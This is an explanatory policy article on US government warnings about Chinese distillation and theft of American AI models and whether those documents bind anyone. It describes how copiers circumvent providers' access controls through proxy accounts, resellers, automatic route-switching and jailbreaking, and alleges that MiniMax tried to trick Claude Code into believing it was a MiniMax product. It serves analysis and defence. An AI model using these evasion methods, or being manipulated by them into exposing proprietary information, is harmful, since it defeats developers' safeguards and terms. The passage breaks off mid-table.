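# US government warnings about the theft of AI models, and whether they can be enforced

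## How AI models are copied, and which government documents are binding

Since 2024 the US government has warned that foreign competitors, mostly Chinese companies, are copying American artificial intelligence. The warnings concern large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code in reply to a request. Developing one takes expensive chips, large amounts of data and many engineers, and a rival that copies it avoids part of that cost. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale" copying in memorandum NSTM-4. In September three security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

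Neither document creates a crime or a penalty. Whether such documents change anything for the copiers or the companies they copy depends on exactly what was copied and what kind of document the government issued. News coverage tends to be unclear about both.

### Weights, secrets and answers

Officials and reporters use the word "theft" for quite different acts. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026, covers people who send a model questions and keep the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* also uses the word "steal" for this practice, though nobody in the story broke into anything in the ordinary sense.

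The most complete way to copy a model is to copy its weights. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model gives useful replies. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough suitable chips can run the model at full strength, without paying the developer or following its rules, and can retrain it to drop its safeguards. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The hard part is getting the file, because a thief has to break into the servers of the developer or of a cloud company that hosts the model, or use the credentials of someone with access. Meta shared its LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but in March 2023, about a week after its release, it appeared as a public download. As far as anyone knows, a recipient passed the file on and no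 break-in was involved.

An employee can also take the secrets behind a model without copying the model itself. Training methods, source code, chip designs and notes on failed experiments are all valuable to a competitor. In 2024, according to Axios, federal prosecutors charged a former Google software engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies. The files in that case concerned the chips and software of Google's supercomputing data centres. The recipient of such files still needs hardware, data and staff to build a working model, but avoids a lot of trial and error and can use the knowledge again for the next one.

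In distillation, a developer sends questions to somebody else's model and trains its own model on the answers. This takes no intruder or insider, only the access a customer has, usually through an application programming interface (API), the paid channel by which software sends requests to a model. The developer never sees the original model's weights, but it ends up with a different model that has some of the same capabilities, such as writing code or working through a legal problem.

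Defences against one of these acts may be useless against another. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, lists help with personnel vetting and data centre security, and names "malicious distillation attacks" among the threats. Vetting and data centre security make it harder to steal weights or secrets, but they do very little to stop someone who copies a model by using it as a customer.

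### How distillation works

The copier starts with a model it already controls, the "student", and picks a stronger model to copy, the "teacher". *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against such copying, assumes the attacker has only access to the teacher's API, a base student model, and the computing power to train it further.

The copier first chooses the prompts, or requests, to send to the teacher. To make the student better at programming, the copier sends many variations of programming tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that focused on coding, the use of software tools and reasoning. In some prompts, the copiers asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. This gives the student a method to imitate as well as a result.

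Next the copier collects the replies. In the notation of *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the student's developer submits queries *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the teacher *T* returns a response *r*ᵢ = *T*(*q*ᵢ) to each, and the pairs (*q*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) form the training set.

Some of the replies will be wrong, so a careful copier filters them. It can run the code to see whether it works, check a mathematical answer against a known solution, or ask the same question several times and combine the replies. *DistillGuard* treats these steps as refinements that can only improve on the naive method, so a defence that fails against the naive method will also fail against the refined ones.

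The next step is training, in which the student reads a prompt and estimates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The training program compares this estimate with the token the teacher produced and adjusts the student's weights slightly to make that token more probable. It minimises the sum of −log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *q*ᵢ) over all the pairs, where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's response *r*ᵢ to the prompt *q*ᵢ. After enough adjustments, the student answers in the teacher's manner, including on new prompts that resemble the old ones.

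In a variant of this method, the teacher model scores the student model's attempts at a task instead of supplying answers, and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used Claude this way.

Even a small set of a model's answers can be worth collecting. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They described the process in an academic paper, which suggests they did not think they were stealing.

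The campaigns that worry Washington are much larger. Take 28.8 million exchanges, a count that figures in the dispute over Alibaba, and assume that each exchange, prompt and reply together, runs to 2,000 tokens:

28,800,000 × 2,000 = 57,600,000,000

That is about 58 billion tokens, or some 43 billion words, the equivalent of 430,000 books of 100,000 words each. The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is a guess. At 500 tokens the total is 14 billion, and at 10,000, which is plausible for long programming sessions, it is 288 billion. Filtering would remove some of this text. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 58 billion would be about 0.4 percent of the text used to train a large model from scratch. The number of exchanges is about 2,700 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. Distilled text on this scale doesn't replace a model's basic training,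 but it is a very large supply for the later stage, in which a developer teaches the model particular skills.

### Why the result is only an approximation

An API returns text but not the model's weights, and it usually hides most of the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it didn't output. The student is therefore trained on the teacher's choices without information about how close the alternatives were. The prompts also cover only what the copier thought to ask, and outside that range the student relies on its earlier training. A smaller student may lack the capacity to reproduce the teacher's outputs even on the prompts used to train it, and it picks up any of the teacher's mistakes that the filter misses.

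The same gap affects safeguards. Someone who copies a model by collecting its good answers about programming has no reason to collect its refusals to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic has similarly argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

In a passage of NSTM-4 quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios conceded that models from distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He objected that they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. How much distillation contributes to the quality of Chinese models is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, as AsiaOne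 reported. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

### Customers who are not supposed to be customers

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic called the method "widely used and legitimate" in the same post that accused three Chinese companies of abusing it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the FBI, the electronic intelligence agency NSA (National Security Agency) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), makes a similar concession. China's commerce ministry based its reply on the same point. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American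 companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

The American complaint therefore has to be that copiers lack permission, use deception and operate on a large scale, a combination Kratsios calls adversarial distillation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use, which are contracts with their customers, restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China. Copiers get around these limits by buying through resellers and spreading requests over many accounts so that no single account stands out. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, a number a busy programmer could send for legitimate work.

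A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as the same narrow task arriving in thousands of slight variations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared this to looking for needles in "an enormous haystack" in an Associated Press report carried by Connecticut Public (2026). Distillation is also harder to challenge legally than possession of a stolen weights file, which belongs to another company. The distiller has their own model and a history of purchases, so an accuser must show who was behind the accounts, what they agreed to and what they did with the answers.

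### Which documents bind whom

Several kinds of US government documents address the copying of AI models, and some are much more binding than others. The table lists them from most to least binding.

| Document | Whom it binds | How it comes about | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, private companies included | Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | Prosecution, civil penalties or private lawsuits, depending on the statute |
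| Regulation | Everyone within its terms | An agency issues it under a power that Congress has granted, usually after inviting public comment | The penalties that the underlying statute sets |
| Order or licence condition | The party to whom the agency addresses it | An agency applies a statute or regulation to a particular case | The same penalties, and often the loss of the licence |
| Presidential memorandum | Executive agencies and their officials | The president signs it | Correction or dismissal from above |
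| Agency advisory | No one | Agency staff write and publish it | Nothing, unless some other law makes the omission matter |

The table excludes bills because they are not binding until they become law. The House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026, but this changed nobody's legal duties. The Commerce Department, by contrast, can bind exporters almost immediately because Congress has exempted export-control rules from the usual requirement of public comment. It sometimes does this through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the department has considered any comments.

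The most important distinction here is between a regulation and a presidential memorandum, and it comes from the Constitution. Congress makes the law. The president can tell executive branch officials how to use the powers Congress has given them, but cannot create a new duty for a private company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that power.

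The legal force of a presidential directive depends on the authority behind it, not its title. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a directive has the same legal effect whether or not it is called an "executive order". The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block foreigners' property and forbid dealings with them after declaring a national emergency. An order under that Act binds American companies, which face civil and criminal penalties for violating it. A memorandum that rests solely on the president's authority over the executive branch binds only federal agencies.

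In NSPM-11, Trump gave several agency heads 120 days to develop partnerships against distillation and other threats, but only with "willing" companies. Developers can decline to take part. The memorandum also contains the standard clause that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that wants the promised help cannot sue for it.

The memorandum has one stronger provision, in which Trump directed the national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Here the government acts as a customer, and losing a large customer can hurt a company more than a fine. But those policies mostly concern whether the AI systems the government itself uses are reliable, who can switch them off, and whether they carry ideological bias. Using the provision against a developer merely because it guarded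 its commercial API badly would be a stretch.

NSTM-4 ranks lower still, since Kratsios signed it rather than the president. The September advisory ranks lowest. In it, the agencies "recommend" measures to AI companies, and a company doesn't break any rule by ignoring them.

Nonbinding guidance can still be useful, as an example from antitrust law shows. American developers would catch more copiers if they shared information, but competitors who do so risk an antitrust case. Just Security describes how the government handled the same concern about cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing, and in 2015 Congress put that protection into a statute. The article recommends both steps for distillation. A statement alone would tell companies how the two agencies intend to act,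 but it would not stop a private plaintiff from suing, and the agencies' next leaders could withdraw it.

### What "enforcement effect" means

A government document can have direct legal force, indirect legal force or practical influence on conduct. People who ask whether a warning "has teeth" may mean any of these.

A document has direct legal force if an agency or a court can penalise someone for disobeying it. Statutes, regulations, orders and licence conditions have this force. An advisory has none, and a presidential memorandum normally has none outside the government.

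A document has indirect legal force if it changes how some other law applies. It can serve as evidence, if a judge accepts an official finding as some proof that copying took place. It can also serve as notice. If a reseller of API access reads in an advisory that customers like its own are copying models, and carries on as before, it will have trouble pleading ignorance in a later lawsuit. Finally, a document can supply a standard of care, a measure of what a sensible company would have done. This may hurt the victim, because the law protects a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and a defendant accused of taking one could point to every official recommendation the owner didn't follow. In each case, the document has this effect only if a court accepts the argument.

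Practical influence means changes in behavior that no law requires. For example, a developer might check new accounts more strictly, a cloud company might drop a suspicious customer, or a diplomat might raise the subject. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats the day after NSTM-4 to warn foreign counterparts about three Chinese companies. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters, made no concrete commitments.

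The warnings' practical influence is their hardest effect to prove. Anthropic was already building detection tools and sharing technical indicators with other laboratories in February 2026, two months before NSTM-4, so stricter checks after April are not necessarily due to Kratsios. Binding rules also make the warnings' influence harder to isolate. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, one of the six companies in the September advisory, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. That delay would be an effect of chip restrictions, which carry penalties, rather than of the advisory.

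## White House directives on the theft of AI models

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which treated the copying of American models as a job for counterintelligence. The memorandum carried out an instruction in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to the American Presidency Project's text, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Biden addressed it to cabinet secretaries and the heads of intelligence agencies, and told them what they "shall" do. They had 90 days to review whether the government's intelligence priorities covered foreign threats to American AI, and 180 days to identify the most likely ways for foreign actors to compromise the AI supply chain. The memorandum used the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make a model much cheaper to recreate or use, with model weights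 as the main example.

Both deadlines, 22 January and 22 April 2025, fell after Biden had left office. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back, and in June 2026 he cancelled the memorandum with one sentence of NSPM-11. In the meantime, an agency that ignored Biden's instructions risked only the disapproval of Trump, who hadn't written them.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is weaker in form, since its proposals are headed "Recommended Policy Actions". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, notes that the plan applies mainly to the government. The White House recommended that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders. It also proposed a centre, led by Homeland Security, through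 which companies and agencies would exchange warnings about attacks on AI systems. It set no deadline for either proposal, and the passage on protecting developers doesn't mention distillation.

### NSTM-4

Kratsios sent NSTM-4 to the heads of executive departments and agencies on 23 April 2026. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, run by foreign entities based principally in China. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide the real customer behind an intermediary, and jailbreaking, meaning prompts designed to get a model past its restrictions, to expose proprietary information. Defense One (2026) reported that Kratsios named no companies. Just Security pointed out that the public evidence still consisted of disclosures by the developers who said they had been copied.

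Kratsios limited the accusation to industrial-scale campaigns that are "surreptitious" and "unauthorized." Whether a customer has permission depends largely on the provider's terms of use, so the distinction between legitimate and adversarial distillation rests in large part on a private contract. The promises to inform companies and to seek accountability also apply only to "foreign actors." If an American start-up trained its model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms, Anthropic might take action against it, but NSTM-4 does not address such cases.

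Kratsios admits that the copies fall short of the originals, which makes the memorandum more credible because it weakens his own case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), he also warned that distillation campaigns can be used to remove security protocols and the mechanisms that keep a model's answers ideologically neutral. This claim is harder to assess because safeguards tend to get lost in distillation anyway, so weak safeguards in a distilled model are poor evidence that anyone set out to remove them.

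The rest of NSTM-4 is four commitments by the government:

1. to share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved";
2. to enable companies to coordinate better against such attacks;
3. to work with industry on best practices for identifying, mitigating and remedying industrial-scale distillation;
4. to "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable".

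None of these directives sets a deadline, names a responsible agency or specifies how many exchanges make copying industrial. Digital Policy Alert lists the memorandum under "cybersecurity regulation" and records that it took effect when it was issued, but it is unclear what officials had to do at that point to comply.

Kratsios's office can be more demanding than this. In July 2026 it released a report and memorandum on American science, and agencies that fund research had to submit an action plan within 90 days, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). But Congress set up the office to advise the president. It can't prosecute anyone, blacklist a company or set the antitrust authorities' position, so most of what NSTM-4 promises depends on other agencies.

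The fourth commitment is the only one about punishment, and it is the weakest. It commits the government only to "explore" measures, so officials could discuss them, decide to do nothing, and still have kept the commitment. An article in Just Security defends this vagueness, arguing that discretion gives the president leverage because he can hold back penalties while Chinese companies change their behaviour, or give them up in exchange for something in a negotiation. This is a fair account of how sanctions work, but the leverage comes from the power to impose them, which the president already had under existing law. NSTM-4 added only a hint that he might use that power, and a company that has heard many such hints may reasonably ignore it. The same article concedes that the disappointing history of American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft is "a fair warning".

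### The message to foreign governments

The State Department's cable to its diplomats on 24 April was narrower. According to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of *using* models distilled from American ones, and to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up and outreach". It was therefore aimed at buyers of these models, such as foreign ministries, which can't control how a Chinese developer trains a model but can choose a different one.

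The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which Kratsios had not done, and repeated almost word for word his concession that the copies don't match the originals. The two documents were only a day apart, so officials had probably prepared them together. If so, the cable is poor evidence that NSTM-4 prompted the State Department to act.

The department sent a separate démarche, a formal diplomatic message, for delivery in Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, but it had earlier said that its V3 model was trained on data collected from the web and that it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memorandum and the cable as a coordinated escalation of American technology controls. This overstated what Washington had done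 by then, since neither document controlled any technology.

### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Unlike NSTM-4, it has a president's signature, names officials, uses the word "shall" and sets dates. Its instruction on distillation gave the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies, in consultation with Kratsios. Under the White House text, these partnerships "may" include shared threat intelligence, joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and technical support like that given to defence contractors. Because none of these is required, even fairly limited partnerships would satisfy the instruction.

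Some other instructions bear on theft less directly:

- The director of national intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state must develop a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. Neither task has a deadline.
- The same defence and intelligence chiefs had 120 days to draw up a joint strategy and guidance with baseline AI security practices for the agencies that do national security work.
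- Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The public text never mentions model weights, and whatever the annex contains, outsiders can't check whether anyone is following it.

These instructions bind only the officials Trump gave them to, as far as existing law and the budget allow. Officials who miss a deadline answer to Trump and perhaps to a congressional committee.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become requirements in government contracts. A baseline security practice could then bind any AI company that signed a contract including it. The power to terminate contracts, which also covers subcontractors, matters more for models run under a government contract than for a commercial API. The policies it enforces include the confidentiality of AI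 systems across the national security agencies, so a contractor that repeatedly let outsiders reach the models it ran for the military would be an obvious candidate for termination. An agency that can't do without an offending company may grant a waiver of up to a year, but its head must report the waiver to Kratsios and the national security adviser within 30 days.

A developer that sells nothing to these agencies has no such contract to lose.

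### What the government can pass on

Information sharing is the most practical of NSTM-4's commitments, because the government and the companies see different parts of a distillation campaign. A developer may spot a suspicious pattern across 3,000 accounts without knowing who is paying for them. An intelligence agency might know that a reseller works for a Chinese laboratory but cannot see the reseller's prompts. If the agency passes on the reseller's name, the developer can search its own records for linked accounts and close them.

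Secrecy is usually the obstacle to sharing warnings. If a warning reveals how an agency learned something, the agency may lose its source, so officials have to remove the revealing details or restrict the warning to company staff with security clearances. By then the accounts involved may be gone. Published warnings tend to be general, such as a list of tactics. The September advisory, which also named companies, is the most visible product of this commitment so far.

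The government can also pass warnings between companies. Anthropic can report a suspicious network to an agency, which can then warn OpenAI and Google. The three companies do not have to agree on anything, which matters because the main federal law against collusion applies to agreements. But this is slower than having the companies' engineers call each other, and it depends on the agency taking an interest.

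### What rival companies may tell each other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information directly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, before NSTM-4, that they were using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023, to detect distillation attempts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August, says flatly that American companies are not collaborating to stop the copying. Testimony by the forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, largely explains the discrepancy between the two accounts. He said that members have taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The forum also doesn't include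 SpaceXAI or any start-ups, so a copier could move to a provider that doesn't get the warnings.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, which helps explain why company lawyers worry about risks that look small.

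Suppose that Anthropic finds a reseller running thousands of accounts for a copier and wants to tell OpenAI. How risky this is depends on what it says:

- **Technical signs of the campaign.** Just Security, citing the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, mentions account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare codes and find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. (An ordinary hash changes completely if the copier alters one letter, so this catches lazy copiers.) Narrow sharing of this kind would probably pass the rule of reason.
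- **Commercial details.** The reseller's spending, its discounts and the products it uses are helpful for spotting a copier, and they are also what a competitor would like to know. In their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, notes.
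- **A joint ban.** If the two companies agree that neither will serve the reseller, it could accuse them of a group boycott. They avoid most of this risk if each receives the information and then makes its own decision.
- **A joint delay.** Rivals might agree to offer new models only to trusted partners for some months, so that copiers have to wait. Since one open model is enough for a copier, this works only if every company with a comparable model takes part. An agreement to sell less is also close to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a court could treat it as illegal per se.

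The law therefore allows more of the first kind of exchange than the companies have carried out. But they have some reason to be cautious. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and a company that asks either agency for an opinion on a specific plan can wait months for an answer. The agencies have asked the public whether new guidelines should cover information and data sharing, among other topics. As of August they had issued nothing on AI security, despite Kratsios's promise in April to enable coordination.

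The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced on 23 July by a Republican and a Democrat from each chamber of Congress, would go further. It would protect companies that share information or help each other against listed AI risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. To rely on it, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Just Security's article strongly supports the bill. Its writers had worked on an earlier proposal, and they disclosed that their institute had advised the sponsors' offices.

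The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of AI, which creates a political problem. Companies want to be able to coordinate a slowdown for safety reasons, but officials are suspicious. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed a request for a broad exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators sought to attach an exemption to the annual defence legislation (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection at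 all. Permission to swap lists of fraudulent accounts is a much smaller request, and Congress could grant it separately.

Delay is harmful here. In the cybersecurity precedent, 20 months passed between the agencies' statement and the statute. Meserole testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12 to 18 months to four to six months, partly because of distillation. He represents the companies that want relief, but even the earlier lead was shorter than 20 months.

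### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

The statute in that precedent is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, called CISA 2015 to distinguish it from the agency with the same initials. It protects companies that share threat information under it from some lawsuits and from antitrust claims, and it shields what they give the government from public records requests and certain uses by regulators, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) explains.

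It is doubtful whether distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat under the act. Just Security argues that the act was written for traditional cybersecurity and does not cover the new AI risks. However, the act defines a threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a computer system or the information in it, and it lets companies share information about methods of defeating a security control. Jailbreaking and false identities arguably fit, at least where the copier extracts something confidential. But Congress excluded conduct that *solely* violates a consumer's terms of service. A copier who signs up under a real name, pays the bill and trains a model on ordinary answers has done little more than violate the terms of service, though a developer could reply that a business API contract is not a consumer agreement.

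Even where the act applies, it does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or price information. A file of suspicious accounts closely resembles a customer list. Companies must also remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat, which takes care when the evidence consists of names, payment cards and prompts.

The protections are in force for now. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress later revived them and extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, DiMolfetta reported in November (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber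 threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. The main obstacle to renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the committee responsible, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Matishak (2026) reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House leaders introduced another stopgap bill on 8 December, which would briefly extend the cyber information-sharing law again. If the law lapses again, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but their lawyers would have to assess each new exchange without that protection.

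## The September 2026 advisory naming six Chinese companies

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models on an industrial scale. Kratsios had named no company in NSTM-4, and the State Department's cable had named three. The agencies also listed the American models that each company had allegedly copied and the skills it wanted from them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far.

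CISA said in its announcement that the advisory was meant to raise awareness (Manufacturing Business Technology, *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*). The agencies describe a breach of contract, in which the companies violated the American developers' terms of use by getting around restrictions on access. The agencies name no broken statute in their summary or in their allegations against each company. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* went further than the agencies' summary by calling the distillation illegal.

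### The allegations

The NSA, CISA and FBI say the six companies together extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, starting no later than the end of 2024. The agencies give few figures for individual companies.

| Company | Period | American models | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 entries: four Claude, two Gemini, five GPT and Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic functions, for R1 and V3 |
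| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Software engineering, mathematics and training data, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service dialogue and image creation, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, two other Claude entries and three Gemini models | Step-by-step reasoning and software engineering, for M2 |
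| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude and five GPT-5 models | Coding and agentic functions, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

("Agentic functions" are those a model needs to carry out a long task by itself, such as using a web browser or running code.)

Much of the document concerns how the requests reached the American developers. Some went through the developers' own APIs, some through cloud companies, and others through aggregators, which sell access to many developers' models under one account and strip out data that would identify the user. The agencies also describe "transfer stations", Chinese resellers that hide where a request came from. When a developer blocked one route, the copiers' software automatically switched to another. It also tested whether the developer had started to degrade its answers. According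 to SecureWorld, StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work evenly across them. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

Someone with the right records could confirm these claims about conduct. The agencies also draw two broader conclusions that are harder to support.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. Scale alone can't settle this, because billions of tokens are a tiny share of a model's basic training but a large supply for the later stages. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage, so a few million good answers from Claude or GPT could have replaced all of them. Whether they did depends on how many of the answers DeepSeek used in training,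 and the agencies don't give that figure.

The other conclusion is that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies followed the normal convention of American intelligence analysts, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) rightly pointed out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice, is stronger than the original. Awareness by September 2026 would also mean little, because Beijing could hardly have missed the public accusations that Anthropic made against three of the companies in February and Kratsios made against Moonshot in July. Whether Chinese officials knew in late 2024 is a much more interesting question, but the agencies don't separate the two dates.

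As Chen and Li report, part of the agencies' argument is that distillation strengthens Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities. The think tank CNAS (2026) had made a similar case in June, citing a Chinese army unit for psychological warfare against Taiwan that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models, but it doesn't show how much worse those models would have been without answers from American models in their training data.

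### What the agencies disclosed

The company-by-company allegations carry a single footnote, and it leads to a document by one of the accused. The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation, and they cite DeepSeek's technical report on V3 for the number. DeepSeek calculated it from the rental price of the chips:

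2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The technical report states that the figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. So the agencies are right that it isn't the full cost of V3, but DeepSeek had already said so. The footnote supports the number but doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on American models' answers.

Some of the advisory's other details had already appeared in Anthropic's post of February 2026. Both documents describe networks of proxy accounts, and both report that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, the advisory doesn't independently confirm them. But Anthropic can't have been the agencies' only source, because it sees requests to Claude, not to Gemini or Grok. The agencies must also have had information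 from other developers, from resellers or cloud companies, or from their own intelligence work. They may have left the source unnamed to protect it.

Chen and Li, who write for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, concluded that the agencies provided no evidence. That is close to the truth as far as the public can see, because only detailed allegations are visible. The detail does let outsiders look for mistakes. They can compare the lists with release dates and licences. Because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish weights, they can also download several of the Chinese models in question and look for signs that they were trained on another model's outputs.

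Such traces are hard to interpret, though. Soon after V3's release in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. A model distilled from ChatGPT might do that, but so might one trained on web pages containing text that people had copied from ChatGPT. The American developers' account logs and the Chinese developers' training data would settle the matter, but neither is public.

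### The model lists and the calendar

The agencies say DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025 and was used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the American models on the list came out after those dates.

| Model on the DeepSeek list | Release | Next V3 or R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
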